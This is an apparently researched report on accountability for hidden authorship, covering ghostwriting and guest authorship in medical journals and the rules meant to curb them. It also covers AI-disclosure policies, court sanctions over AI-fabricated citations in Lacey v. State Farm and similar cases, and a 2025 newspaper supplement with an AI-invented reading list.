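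The 2022 version of the Good Publication Practice (GPP) guidelines calls for disclosure of writing support and leaves responsibility for the content with the authors, according to AMWA's summary, *Good Publication Practice (GPP) Guidelines*. It also accepts that a medical writer may qualify as an author. ISMPP (2024) reported that Elizabeth Wager, who helped write the first three versions, has explained that the language on payment was meant to stop companies paying experts to lend their names to ghostwritten papers. Under the current wording in ISMPP's *GPP 2022 Frequently Asked Questions*, a contract may state that nobody receives money for appearing on the author list. Under the same passage, professional writers' salaries do not disqualify them from authorship.

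By 2007 only six drug companies had endorsed the guidelines, and another 18 contract research and communications firms had agreed to follow them and recommend them to clients. *Medical Ghost-Writing* reports that one of these communications firms later appeared in a ghostwriting story, and raises the concern that honest writers will comply while "business carries on as usual for the dishonest sector".

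Supporters of professional writing help cite research that found fewer retractions for misconduct among papers that used it. This is weak evidence about ghostwriting, because retraction depends on somebody finding the problem and an editor acting on it, and even the article on Study 329 has not been retracted.

### Counting the ghosts and the guests

Most estimates of how many articles list the wrong authors come from asking the authors themselves. Annette Flanagin, an editor at *JAMA*, and her colleagues surveyed corresponding authors of articles published in six medical journals in 1996. *Transgression in scientific communication* (Kotur, 2010) gives the results. Wislar, Flanagin and colleagues (2011) repeated the survey for articles from 2008 in *Honorary and ghost authorship in high impact biomedical journals*.

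*Ghost Authorship in Industry-Initiated Randomised Trials* (Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2007) relied on documents rather than a survey. It compared the protocols of trials approved by two Danish ethics committees in 1994 and 1995 with the published articles. It counted a trial as having a ghost author if the person who wrote the protocol, ran the statistics or wrote the manuscript was not named anywhere in the article, including the acknowledgements. For guest authors, the broadest source is *Honorary authorship is highly prevalent in health sciences* (Meursinge Reynders, ter Riet and colleagues, 2024), a meta-analysis of 19 surveys.

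| Study | Material | Ghost authors | Guest authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flanagin and colleagues | Authors' answers about 809 articles from 1996 | 11% of articles | 19% of articles |
| Wislar and colleagues | Authors' answers about 630 articles from 2008 | 8% | 18% |
| Gøtzsche and colleagues | Protocols and articles for 44 industry trials | 75%, or 91% if people who were only acknowledged count | Not measured |
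| Meursinge Reynders and colleagues | 19 surveys in the health sciences | Not measured | 18% by respondents' own judgement, 51% by the contributions they listed |

The two Flanagin surveys come closest to a before-and-after test of the authorship criteria. Ghost authorship fell by about a third, a statistically significant drop, while guest authorship barely changed. Journals had begun printing lists of who did what in those years, which may have helped. But half of the journals in the second survey were different from those in the first, and there was no comparison group of journals without rules. By 2008 newspapers had run several stories on ghostwriting, so authors may have become more careful about what they admitted in a survey.

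The gap between 8 or 11% and 75% arises partly because the studies looked at different things. Gøtzsche and colleagues covered only trials that companies had started, where ghost authors are most likely. The surveys also covered editorials and reviews, and relied on the listed authors knowing who else had worked on the article. *Ghost Management*, an analysis of how drug companies organise publications, argues that guest authors may see too little of the process to realise that a company is managing it. In the Danish trials, 26 protocols stated explicitly that the company would analyse the data or write the report or manuscript. Only five protocols named the person who wrote them. All five were company employees, and none was named in the published article, although one protocol stated that its author would be.

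In 31 of the trials, the missing people the researchers could identify were statisticians, though the 75% figure is often quoted as if it were about ghostwriters. Four articles thanked a medical writer, and the documents gave almost no way to tell how many other writers went unmentioned. Wager objected in a commentary, *Authors, Ghosts, Damned Lies, and Statisticians* (2007), that the definition of a ghost author followed the ICMJE criteria only loosely. This matters more for the 91% figure, which includes people the articles thanked, than for the 75%, since a statistician who appears nowhere in an article is hidden from readers whether or not she deserved to be an author. Because the study covers one period, it can show that ghost authorship was common despite the rules, but not whether the rules had reduced it.

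Estimates of guest authorship depended on how surveyors asked about it. In 11 surveys, researchers read the ICMJE criteria and then said whether any co-author fell short of them, and 18% said yes. In 15 surveys, researchers reported which co-authors had done nothing beyond tasks such as obtaining funding, recruiting patients or approving the manuscript. When the surveyors applied the criteria to those answers themselves, 51% of respondents had a guest author on the paper. Differences between the surveys could explain some of the gap, but it looks as though many researchers know the rule and either apply it leniently to their colleagues or think it too strict to follow.

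Meursinge Reynders and colleagues rated their confidence in all of these results as low or critically low. Nearly all the surveys had response rates below 50%, and people who care about authorship are probably more likely to answer. Marcelino (2026), in *Beyond genuine collaboration*, concludes that guest authorship has persisted through three decades of guidelines because universities reward long publication lists. That seems right, although without a comparison group it's impossible to say how common guest authorship would have been with no guidelines.

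The best recent evidence on medical communication companies comes from *A portrait of commissioned literature* (Bernisson, 2026), a study of 29,911 commissioned papers. Most of them were included because they acknowledged medical writing, so the full set can't show how often papers fail to do so. A more useful group is the 4,784 papers that Bernisson found on the companies' websites or in lists of publications released through litigation. Of these, 868 (18%) named such a company in the acknowledgements and 1,609 (34%) had one among the authors' affiliations, so at least 48% named one in neither place.

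This is not a count of ghostwritten papers, because some of these firms also do research and the database may lack the acknowledgements of older articles. The Research Triangle Institute alone accounts for 1,117 of the 1,609 affiliations. But it is odd that a firm can advertise an article on its website while the article's readers cannot know that the firm was involved.

Bernisson also found that publishers have a stake in the trade. InScience Communications, the company most often acknowledged in the papers, belongs to Springer Nature, and at least 119 of the papers it worked on appeared in Springer Nature journals. A publisher that earns money from both writing and publishing papers is not well placed to investigate how they were written.

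### JAMA asks for a second statistician

In 2005 *JAMA* introduced a stricter rule than the committee's. If only a company's own statisticians had analysed an industry-funded trial, the journal would not publish it until a statistician at an academic institution had analysed the data independently. The rule addressed the problem in the Danish trials, where the person who had produced the numbers usually went unnamed, and it didn't rely on anyone's description of their own role.

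In *JAMA Published Fewer Industry-Funded Studies after Introducing a Requirement for Independent Statistical Analysis*, Wager and colleagues (2010) compared the randomised trials published in *JAMA* in the three years before and after the rule with those in *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had no such requirement. *JAMA* published fewer industry-funded trials afterwards, and the other two journals had no matching drop.

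The comparison journals make it fairly likely that the rule caused the fall. Because the study looked only at published articles, it cannot show whether companies stopped submitting or editors rejected more. Nor did it examine whether the trials *JAMA* published became more accurate, which was the purpose of the rule. A company facing extra cost, a delay and the risk of an awkward second result could send its trial to a rival journal of equal standing. If *The Lancet* then published the same article without a second analysis, *JAMA* would have succeeded in deterring a bad trial, but readers would have gained nothing.

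*JAMA* withdrew the requirement in 2013. The demand itself was reasonable, and the weakness was that one journal made it alone.

The committee has since adopted a milder version for all journals that follow its recommendations. Under the January 2026 revision (ICMJE, 2026), every author should be able to review the data behind the results. When academics work with a company, at least one of them should have accessed the primary data and be able to take part in the analysis, and the research contract should guarantee this. Editors may now ask which authors had that access, a question the psychiatrists on Study 329 would have struggled to answer. A false answer would still be hard to detect, and the revision is too recent for anyone to have measured its effect.

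### Registration before the first patient

Trial registration requires a sponsor to enter a trial in a public database and state its primary outcomes before enrolling patients, so anyone can later compare the plan with the published article. If Study 329 had been registered this way, a reader could have found its two original outcomes in a few minutes, without a lawsuit.

In 2004 the ICMJE journals announced that they would refuse to publish unregistered trials, starting with those that began enrolling in July 2005. *What Medical Writing Means To Me* describes the announcement as a massive boost to registration, which had been progressing slowly. *JAMA*, *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* acted together, so a sponsor could not avoid the rule by submitting to another leading journal.

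In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. None of the earlier trials had registered its primary outcome in advance, and all of the later ones had.

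A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Kaplan and Irvin also checked whether later trials had more often compared a drug with another treatment instead of a placebo, or had different levels of industry funding, and neither explained the change. The obvious explanation is that researchers used to choose their main outcome after seeing the results, and that registration stopped them.

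It is a good explanation but not an established one. Ordinary care for heart disease improved greatly over those decades, which left new drugs less room to do better. Every trial in the later group was registered, so the study cannot compare them with unregistered trials from the same years. The study also divides the trials at 2000, when the American register opened, five years before the journals' requirement. It therefore supports registration as a practice but provides little evidence of how much the journals' threat added. It also covers large publicly funded trials, whose investigators may behave differently from a company with a drug to sell.

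Registration works only if somebody compares the registry entry with the published paper. Registry entries are public, so a critic, a competitor or a student can do this without the authors' cooperation. That is an advantage over an acknowledgement, which readers have to take on trust.

### What authors must disclose about AI

In its authorship rules, ICMJE treats a chatbot much like a hired writer. Authors must state at submission, in both the cover letter and the article, whether they used AI. They report help with writing in the acknowledgements and the use of AI for data collection, analysis or figures in the methods. Like the medical writers' association, ICMJE does not accept chatbots as authors because they cannot be accountable, so the human authors are responsible for everything a chatbot produced.

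A company could make its ghostwriter eligible for authorship by sending her the final draft and asking her to take responsibility for it. It cannot do the same for a chatbot, so the people who sign have to take responsibility for text that perhaps none of them wrote.

The January 2026 revision of the ICMJE recommendations added a section on AI. Under ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, anyone who uses AI, including reviewers and editors, should name the tool and its purpose. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* warns that failure to disclose "may be construed as misconduct in some circumstances", but does not list the circumstances.

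*JAMA* and its sister journals issued more detailed rules in August 2026. They reaffirm that authors are responsible for all content, whether or not AI helped to produce it, as NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026) reported. RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026), a summary whose author disclosed using AI to prepare it, lists the main provisions:

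| Use of AI | *JAMA*'s rule |
|---|---|
| Checking grammar and spelling | Allowed, no disclosure needed |
| Drafting a manuscript, translating, searching the literature | Allowed with disclosure |
| Analysing data or plotting results | Allowed with a full description |
| Generating or formatting references | Banned |
| Writing opinion pieces, letters and online comments | Banned |
| Creating or altering clinical images | Banned unless it is part of the research method |

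Where disclosure applies, authors must give the software's name, version and maker, and say when, where and how they used it. They must also confirm that they take responsibility for the result. Journals asked for much less about Laden, whose role the Study 329 paper described only as "editorial assistance".

Medical communication companies also use AI tools, so a professor may now sign an article that an agency's writer produced with a chatbot. ISMPP issued a position statement on AI in 2023, and its recommendations include disclosure and confidentiality (The Publication Plan, 2023). It published further guidance in September 2025. ISMPP's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes a checklist for writers who use AI to turn a study report into a manuscript, which covers the steps from the minutes of the first meeting to quality control. Another checklist helps writers discuss AI use with authors.

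Those conversations matter because journals make authors responsible for disclosure, and authors may not know what the agency did. Here, voluntary guidance takes the place of a contractual flow-down clause. Employees of GSK and of the agency Prime Global chair the ISMPP group that produced the guidance.

### Declared and detected

Medical journals have quickly adopted rules on AI. *Artificial intelligence policies in neurology journals* reports that 96 of the 97 neurology journals that mention AI in their guidelines require authors to disclose its use. *Endorsement of artificial intelligence guidelines across leading endocrinology journals* reports a similar count for endocrinology, 79 of 84. None of these journals accepts an AI system as an author.

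Few authors disclose AI use. Two research letters in *JAMA*, summarised by Awesome Capital (2026), found that 3.3% of more than 105,000 manuscripts submitted to the *JAMA* journals declared AI use, as did 5.7% of those submitted to the *BMJ* journals. In 68% of the *JAMA* manuscripts that declared AI use, authors had used it to correct or polish the language. At the *BMJ* journals, neither a journal's impact factor nor its acceptance rate was associated with disclosure. The rate may be lower in published work. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* found a disclosure statement in 51 of 2,046 research articles, or 2.5%. *BMC Medical Education* published 24 of the 51.

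Kelly, Neuner and Sabharwal (2026) report in *Variability in Journal and Publisher Policies on Artificial Intelligence Use* that researchers have detected AI-generated text in nearly 90% of peer-reviewed orthopaedic publications, while public disclosure is "extremely low".

Subtracting one figure from the other would not give a reliable rate of undisclosed use, because they describe different fields, AI detectors make mistakes, and a paper can contain a few AI-written sentences that the journal doesn't require anyone to disclose. But even if only a third of manuscripts used AI in a way that required disclosure, a declared rate of 3.3% would mean that about one in ten of their authors complied.

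*Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge in AI-assisted academic writing* (He and Bu, 2025) examined 5,114 journals in all fields and found that about 70% had an AI policy, mostly one that required disclosure. Estimated AI use grew just as fast in journals with a policy as in those without. This alone does not show that the policies failed, because disclosure rules are not meant to stop people using AI. Stronger evidence of failure comes from a full-text search of about 75,000 papers published since 2023, which found that only 76 disclosed AI use. The search may have missed some disclosures, but it would have to have missed a very large number to change this conclusion.

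Asking freelancers about their AI use seemed promising in the interviews by Hwang and colleagues. Journals already ask authors in writing at submission, and very few say yes. Authors probably see the question as one more box on a long form, and a wrong answer has so far carried almost no risk.

Some researchers do not disclose AI use because they are honestly confused about when they should. *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence* (Heaton, 2026) explains that Oxford University Press rewrote its guidelines after a survey found that 74% of researchers were unclear about when to disclose it. *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing* (Matsubara, 2026), an opinion paper by a Japanese obstetrician, points out that many journals exempt grammar checks but not editing, and that the boundary between them is hard to find. Matsubara adds that journals do not explain how they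 treat a disclosure, so authors fear that an editor will mark down a polished paper that admits to AI help.

Clearer rules would deal with authors' confusion about disclosure. The editors of PLOS Medicine (2026) outlined recent updates to their publisher's AI policies in a December editorial, to give authors more clarity about AI use and disclosure. Authors' fear of being penalised is harder to remove, because that would take a public commitment not to penalise disclosure and some evidence that editors keep to it. Future disclosure rates will also be difficult to interpret, because most authors who disclosed AI use to *JAMA* had used it for help with language, and some of them would no longer have to mention it.

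Disclosure is far more common in mathematics, where about half of new papers disclosed contributions from AI by late November 2026, Quanta Magazine reported in *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* Mathematicians' debate is about credit. Thousands of them have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves authorship for humans. OpenAI signs papers as a company, while Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author.

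Part of the difference is probably that other people can check a proof line by line whoever produced it, so admitting to AI help does the author less harm. Readers of a clinical trial have to trust the people who handled the data. Anthropic's practice fails under ICMJE's reasoning because Claude cannot answer for a paper. OpenAI, signing as a company, can answer questions, correct an error and face consequences for a false claim, which is more than some guest authors in medicine have done. Its signature doesn't identify a person who checked the work, but readers of Study 329 would have learned more from a byline reading "SmithKline Beecham" than they did from the list of 22 names.

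### The five questions

| Question | Human writers and guest authors | AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Was the use disclosed? | Partly: many papers now thank a writer, but about half of the papers in Bernisson's smaller group named no communication company | Seldom: 3.3% of manuscripts at the *JAMA* journals and 5.7% at the *BMJ*'s |
| Does a named party answer? | Yes on paper: since 2013 every author has had to accept accountability, though many did too little of the work to explain it | Yes on paper: the human authors answer for whatever the system produced |
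| Can outsiders check? | Partly: anyone can compare a registered trial with its article, but drafts and contracts stay private | Hardly: the ICMJE rules do not oblige authors to keep prompts or drafts |
| Did the consequence reach those who could have prevented it? | Partly: refusing unregistered trials affects the sponsor directly, while a writing firm risks nothing from the journal | Not so far as anyone has measured: the threat of a misconduct finding dates from January 2026 |
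| Was the record corrected? | Rarely: Study 329 has only a notice, and editors leave authorship disputes to institutions | Too early to tell: few undisclosed uses have come to light |

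## Lacey v. State Farm: an AI-drafted outline passed between law firms

Medical journals depend on authors to declare their AI use, and few do. Courts can detect it more easily because legal briefs cite earlier rulings that anyone can look up, and a judge who finds a false citation can make the lawyers explain it under oath. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, the lawyers' explanations show, almost day by day, how AI-generated research passed between two law firms and into a brief that nobody had checked.

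Jacquelyn Lacey sued the insurer State Farm, accusing it of denying or delaying coverage in bad faith. State Farm withheld some internal notes on the grounds that they were confidential communications with lawyers. Largely because of the dispute over those notes, the court appointed Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge, as special master in January 2025. A special master is an outsider who decides part of a case on the court's behalf. The record of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025) contains his sanctions order, the lawyers' sworn statements and the firms' defence.

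### From outline to brief in five days

Two firms represented Lacey, because one of her lawyers had moved from Ellis George to the much larger K&L Gates. On 7 April 2025 Wilner asked both sides for a short brief on the withheld notes, due a week later. Trent Copeland, a partner at Ellis George who was preparing for a trial, did some research with CoCounsel and Westlaw's AI tool, both made for lawyers, and with Google's Gemini, and put the results into an outline. On 9 April he emailed it to K&L Gates without mentioning AI.

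| Lawyer | Part in the brief | What he assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Trent Copeland, partner, Ellis George | Made the outline, approved the final draft and signed it | The people drafting the brief would check the citations |
| Keian Vahedy, associate, K&L Gates | Wrote the draft and checked the cases he had found himself | Copeland's cases were accurate and already checked |
| Ryan Keech, partner, K&L Gates | Gave general comments on the draft | Ellis George would check the citations before filing |

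Vahedy had previously worked at Ellis George and trusted its standards. Nobody asked Copeland where his citations came from. As in the flood guide example, each lawyer assumed a colleague had checked them.

K&L Gates's AI policy blocked its lawyers from using AI tools until they had completed training on each one, and neither Vahedy nor Keech had access. But the policy covered only what the firm's own lawyers did, so it did not protect against AI text emailed by another firm.

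### Nine wrong citations out of 27

Wilner received the ten-page brief on 14 April. He found the cited cases persuasive, or at least intriguing, and looked some of them up. One, *Booth v. Allstate*, did not seem to exist. Another was real but did not contain the long passage the brief quoted from it. At about 4 pm he emailed the lawyers about both.

A revised brief arrived two hours later. Vahedy's email said that the references had been "inadvertently included" and that the lawyers had now "addressed and updated" them. Around half a dozen other errors remained. A sentence about the scepticism of "California courts" had previously relied on *Booth* and now cited a ruling from Arizona.

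The lawyers had treated Wilner's two examples as the full list of errors. Keech said he had been confident the problem went no further, and had blamed the formatting and filing trouble Ellis George had been having that day. Copeland knew AI had helped produce the outline, and he supplied the replacement citations, but the email to Wilner did not mention AI. Two bad citations in a small sample should have prompted the lawyers to check all 27. When European regulators found falsified heart tracings at GVK Biosciences, they stopped trusting the laboratory's other records too.

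The next day Wilner ordered them to explain themselves in sworn statements and asked directly whether anyone had used AI. He also required Copeland or Keech to check every citation personally. Copeland admitted using AI three days later. "This problem began with me—full stop", he wrote, though he could not say whether a tool had made the errors or he had copied something incorrectly.

Wilner concluded that about nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way. At least two of the cases did not exist, and several quotations from real rulings were invented. Wilner had not asked about the other nonexistent case, *Davis v. City of Santa Ana*, so it was probably still in the revised brief.

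### Who paid, and for what

Wilner struck out all of Lacey's supplemental briefs and refused the documents she had wanted. He then ordered the two firms to pay $31,100:

- $26,100 for his own fees for dealing with the episode, which State Farm had advanced
- $5,000 towards State Farm's legal fees, which the company put at nearly $25,000

The firms were jointly and severally liable, so State Farm could collect the whole amount from either one. They had already agreed to cover Wilner's fees and to tell Lacey what had happened. They contested the $5,000 and, more importantly, the loss of the motion. They argued that nobody had acted in bad faith, that the brief's legal points were correct despite the bad citations, and that losing the motion would punish Lacey for her lawyers' mistakes.

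Wilner called the argument that the law was right anyway "a pretty weak no-harm, no-foul defense". He accepted that Lacey was not at fault and made sure she would not pay any of the money, but she still lost the motion, which is a real drawback of this kind of sanction. He thought the sanction would be the best deterrent, since lawyers would avoid a shortcut that could lose a client's case.

Wilner didn't penalise any individual lawyer. He described the episode as "a collective debacle" in which both firms had missed chances to prevent the error, before and after his email. He found the lawyers' apologies sincere and saw no justice in "piling on". Copeland had argued that the exposure was enough to stop him and his colleagues from doing it again. Wilner agreed, but said he also had to deter other lawyers.

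Making the firms pay makes sense, because a firm decides whether anyone checks citations before filing. But the person who used AI without disclosing it paid nothing under the order, and $31,100 is a trivial sum for a firm with more than 1,000 lawyers. Other judges have penalized lawyers individually. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, a Wyoming case, the lawyer who drafted the motions paid $3,000, and two who signed them without reading them paid $1,000 each.

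Wilner criticised the lawyers on both sides of the handoff. By sending the research to other lawyers without disclosing "its sketchy AI origins", he wrote, Copeland had "put those professionals in harm's way". But the lawyers at K&L Gates had not asked about AI or checked the research, and Wilner did not excuse them because Copeland had kept silent. He was most critical of the second filing, made after he had warned them. His order doesn't bind other courts or set out a general duty to tell co-counsel about AI use. But it does treat silence between colleagues as misconduct in its own right, which few of the contracts and codes in the medical cases did.

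### The signature

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs or files a court paper certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports its legal claims. In 1989 the US Supreme Court held in *Pavelic & LeFlore* that the signer cannot leave this inquiry to "some trusted subordinate, or to one of his partners". Rule 11 therefore leaves the whole duty with the person who signs, unlike a flow-down clause.

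Copeland had used the AI tools and signed the brief. K&L Gates had done neither and argued that it should therefore face no sanctions. Wilner disagreed. He relied partly on the court's inherent authority to punish abuse of its process, which doesn't depend on a signature but does require something close to bad faith. He found that the two firms' reckless conduct, taken together, met that standard.

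A brief that the signer bought from someone else is a harder test of the rule. In *Dehghani v. Castro*, a 2025 case in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico, the lawyer Felipe Millan had paid $750 for a brief through LAWCLERK, a company that supplies freelance lawyers. He signed it without reading the cases it cited, at least six of which did not exist. He said he could not imagine that a licensed lawyer would make up cases. When his staff contacted the freelancer, they learned that she had destroyed her working documents, as company policy required.

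The judge fined Millan $1,500, twice what he had paid for the brief, and ordered him to report himself to two state bars and the freelancer to hers. Unlike the freelancer in the flood guide example, who could lose a client, she could lose her licence. The destroyed documents are a bigger problem, because a signer needs a contractor's notes to find out how the contractor worked.

In *Mavy v. Commissioner of Social Security Administration* (2025), a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona, the law firm took more precautions than the firms in *Lacey*. Before a contract lawyer wrote the brief, the firm sent her another court's warning about AI-generated citations and told her that it applied everywhere. She confirmed receiving it. A staff lawyer and the firm's owner reviewed her brief, and the owner signed it. Even so, only five to seven of its 19 citations were sound, and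 three of the cited rulings, attributed to real judges of the same court, did not exist.

The warning worked much like a flow-down clause. The contractor had accepted it, but nobody checked whether she had complied. The judge didn't need to decide whether the contractor had used AI, because a false citation breaks Rule 11 either way. The judge removed the owner from the case, struck out the brief, and ordered that letters of apology go to each of the three judges and copies of the order to every judge handling one of the owner's cases. The firm said it would require research logs from its writers and a check of every citation.

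Courts have applied the same rule to teams of lawyers. Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* describes a case in which one lawyer had used ChatGPT and the others did not know. The judge held that everyone who signed the brief had "a nondelegable duty" to inquire into the cited law.

Requiring every signer to check each citation personally can seem excessive when several lawyers sign a long brief. In a concurring opinion discussed by ComplexDiscovery, an appeals judge named Glickman doubted that this should be required, but said that supervisors may have to answer if they neglect training and oversight. This is a reasonable way to divide the work if somebody actually checks the citations. In *Lacey*, all three lawyers could have claimed to be relying on such a division.

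### Do sanctions deter?

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about material that AI invented. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports that it held about 712 decisions from around the world in late December 2025, roughly 90% of them written that year. By November 2026 the total was 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The database leaves out false citations that no judge noticed or wrote about.

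| Quarter of 2026 | Cases |
|---|---|
| First | 462 |
| Second | 435 |
| Third | 376 |
| Fourth, to late November | 117 |

The fall is encouraging but may be smaller than it looks. The 2026 figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years, about 230 more than the total reported in December 2025. If Charlotin has been adding older decisions as he finds them, the counts for the latest quarters will probably grow too.

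Sanctions may not be the cause either. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools. Lawyers are not avoiding AI. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms used it at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Hicks also notes that most of the cases involve people representing themselves, who have no licence to lose and have probably never heard of *Lacey*.

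Some judges think fines have failed. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, which the *Mavy* judge quoted with approval, the court reasoned that if fines and public reprimands worked, "there would not be so many cases to cite". This is limited evidence, because databases of failures omit lawyers who read about a sanction and started checking their citations. Still, the number of US cases involving lawyers rose quickly as sanctions accumulated. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* counted 114 up to early October 2025. eDiscovery Today's *Hallucinations by US Lawyers Aren't as Bad* (2026) reported that the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit was citing 239 by 18 February 2026.

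Pfefferkorn found that 90% of the firms involved were solo practices or had no more than 25 lawyers, so *Lacey*, which involved a larger firm, is unusual. Five lawyers, including the owner of the firm in *Mavy*, appeared in more than one case, and one of them appeared in four within 30 days. Penalties seem to have little effect on the most overworked or careless lawyers.

The errors are also becoming harder to spot. Calvert (2026) notes in *A Ceaseless Struggle* that, according to the Fifth Circuit, they now often take the form of false quotations or false statements of law. Most of the bad citations in *Lacey* already did. A judge or opponent can find an invented case with one search, but has to read a real case to learn that a quotation from it is false. In *Mavy*, the government's lawyers had answered the brief without raising any of its fabrications.

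### Disclose, or just sign?

Judges in Cherokee County, Georgia, now require filers to disclose AI use in motions, according to WSB-TV's *Metro Atlanta judges now requiring AI disclaimers when tools used in court filings* (2026). The Fifth Circuit considered a rule requiring filers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked its output, but declined to adopt it.

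Other courts rely on the signature or on a duty to verify. *New York Courts' AI Guide for Attorneys* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) explains that New York lawyers don't have to disclose AI use but must verify every citation and document it. Florida lawyers now represent, by signing, that they have verified the legal authorities (State Bar of Wisconsin, *Florida Adopts AI Pleading Rule*). Connecticut's judges require independent verification of AI output and threaten sanctions that could end a case (Law360, *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*). *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (Henderson, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit made human review mandatory for all filings that use AI.

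Disclosure can help a judge decide which briefs to check first. Requiring it also forces somebody to ask about AI before filing, which nobody did in *Lacey*. If disclosure had been required, Copeland would have had to answer truthfully or lie to the court, and his colleagues might have seen the answer in time to check his research.

But a lawyer who signs a brief can disclose only the AI use he knows about. Millan thought that a licensed lawyer had written his brief, so he could have honestly declared that it contained no AI work. AI is also built into ordinary legal research tools, including two of the three that Copeland used, so nearly every brief might soon carry the same notice. And a nonexistent case misleads the court whether a person or AI invented it. Pfefferkorn favours making all lawyers declare that they understand AI's fallibility, but expects that some will sign the declaration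 and file false citations anyway.

The signature requirement is probably the better rule for citations, because it covers errors from any source and a judge can test the result. But it applied to every lawyer in these cases and did not stop them. Rules like New York's improve on it by calling for a record of the checking. Disclosure would do more good earlier, when one lawyer hands research to another who still has time to check it. Nobody seems to have compared the number of false citations in courts that do and don't require disclosure.

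### The five questions

| Question | *Lacey* | Briefs by contract lawyers (*Dehghani* and *Mavy*) |
|---|---|---|
| Was the use disclosed? | No: Copeland told neither his co-counsel nor the court until Wilner asked | No: the signing lawyers suspected AI only after judges had questioned the citations |
| Does a named party answer? | Yes: both firms were liable for the full amount | Yes: the signer answered for the contractor's work |
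| Can outsiders check? | Yes: the cited rulings are public, and Wilner could demand sworn statements and see the outline | Mostly: the rulings are public, but the freelancer in *Dehghani* had destroyed her files |
| Did the consequence reach those who could have prevented it? | Largely: the firms paid and lost the motion, but so did their client, who had done nothing wrong | Largely: one signer paid a fine and the other lost her place in the case |
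| Was the record corrected? | Yes: within about three weeks Wilner had struck out the briefs and marked the false citations in red | Yes: Millan filed an amended brief, and the judge in *Mavy* struck out the faulty one |

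## The 2025 newspaper reading list with invented books

Unlike judges, newspaper readers can only complain in public, but in May 2025 their complaints exposed an AI-generated book list in less than a day. The list was part of "Heat Index", a summer supplement that the Chicago Sun-Times and The Philadelphia Inquirer distributed under their own names. Marco Buscaglia, a freelance writer, had compiled the list with ChatGPT for King Features, a unit of Hearst that sells comics, columns and special sections to newspapers.

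King Features banned AI and the Inquirer had a policy against it, but the list still ran because nobody read the supplement closely before publication.

### How the supplement reached readers

Buscaglia put the package together in February, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A syndicated supplement published in The Inquirer had AI-generated content* (2025). Beres and Warzel (2025) reported in *At Least Two Newspapers Syndicated AI Garbage* that he wrote late at night, after a day job editing and proofreading for AT&T. He asked ChatGPT for book recommendations, did not check them, and sent his first draft to King Features, which apparently accepted it without substantive changes. In the Associated Press report *Fictional fiction*, Bauder (2025) could not establish who at the company was supposed to edit it.

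The Sun-Times circulation department had made the deal with King Features to save money. After Melissa Bell became chief executive of the paper's owner, the nonprofit Chicago Public Media, in September 2024, staff asked her whether to continue the special editions, and she quickly approved them. "My reasoning: Let's not sacrifice any revenue," she later wrote, which a former Sun-Times columnist quoted with dismay (Telander, in *What the Sun-Times' AI blunder says about the future of journalism*).

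The department sent the supplement out without showing it to an editor. In 404 Media's *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times*, Victor Lim, a spokesman for the owner, said the paper had never reviewed King Features' inserts. Because they came from a newspaper publisher, he said, "we falsely made the assumption there would be an editorial process for this". The Inquirer's newsroom had no part in editing the supplement either.

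### Ten books out of fifteen

Connecticut Public (2025) reported that only five of the 15 books on the list were real. The other ten were plausible because they were attributed to real, well-known authors. The invented titles included *Tidewater Dreams*, attributed to Isabel Allende, and *The Rainmakers*, attributed to Percival Everett, who had just won a Pulitzer Prize.

One of the other articles quoted a food anthropologist at Cornell University who does not seem to exist. Another quoted a Mark Ellison of Great Smoky Mountains National Park. Beres and Warzel found a real Mark Ellison in the area, but he had never worked for the park service or spoken to Buscaglia.

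Ragan's *Chicago Sun-Times learns artificial intelligence the hard way*, an article for corporate communications staff, reconstructs how the story came out.

| Date and Chicago time | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 15 May | The Inquirer publishes the supplement |
| Sunday 18 May | The Sun-Times publishes it |
| Monday 19 May, around dinnertime | A book blogger, Tina TBR, posts a photo of the list and notes that many titles are fake |
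| Tuesday 20 May, 6:04 am | One of her followers posts it on Bluesky and draws hundreds of comments |
| 8:44 am | An executive emails Bell, who takes the photo for an AI-generated joke |
| 9:19 am | The Sun-Times says that it is looking into the matter |
| 10:46 am | The technology site 404 Media publishes its report |

The Inquirer's version had been out for four days when the blogger posted. The story then became national news in about 16 hours, since anyone can search for a book title. The ghostwriting of the Wyeth articles stayed hidden for a decade. The quotations in "Heat Index" were harder to disprove than the titles because reporters had to contact Ellison and Cornell.

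### What each party said and did

Fox 32 Chicago's *Chicago Sun-Times issues response after publication of fake book list* reproduces a statement King Features gave Chicago Public Media. The company said it had "a strict policy" against its staff, cartoonists, columnists and freelance writers using AI to create content. It said it was ending its relationship with Buscaglia, who had used AI "without disclosing" it. In 404 Media's *Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List With Books That Don't Exist*, Buscaglia said he had "no excuses".

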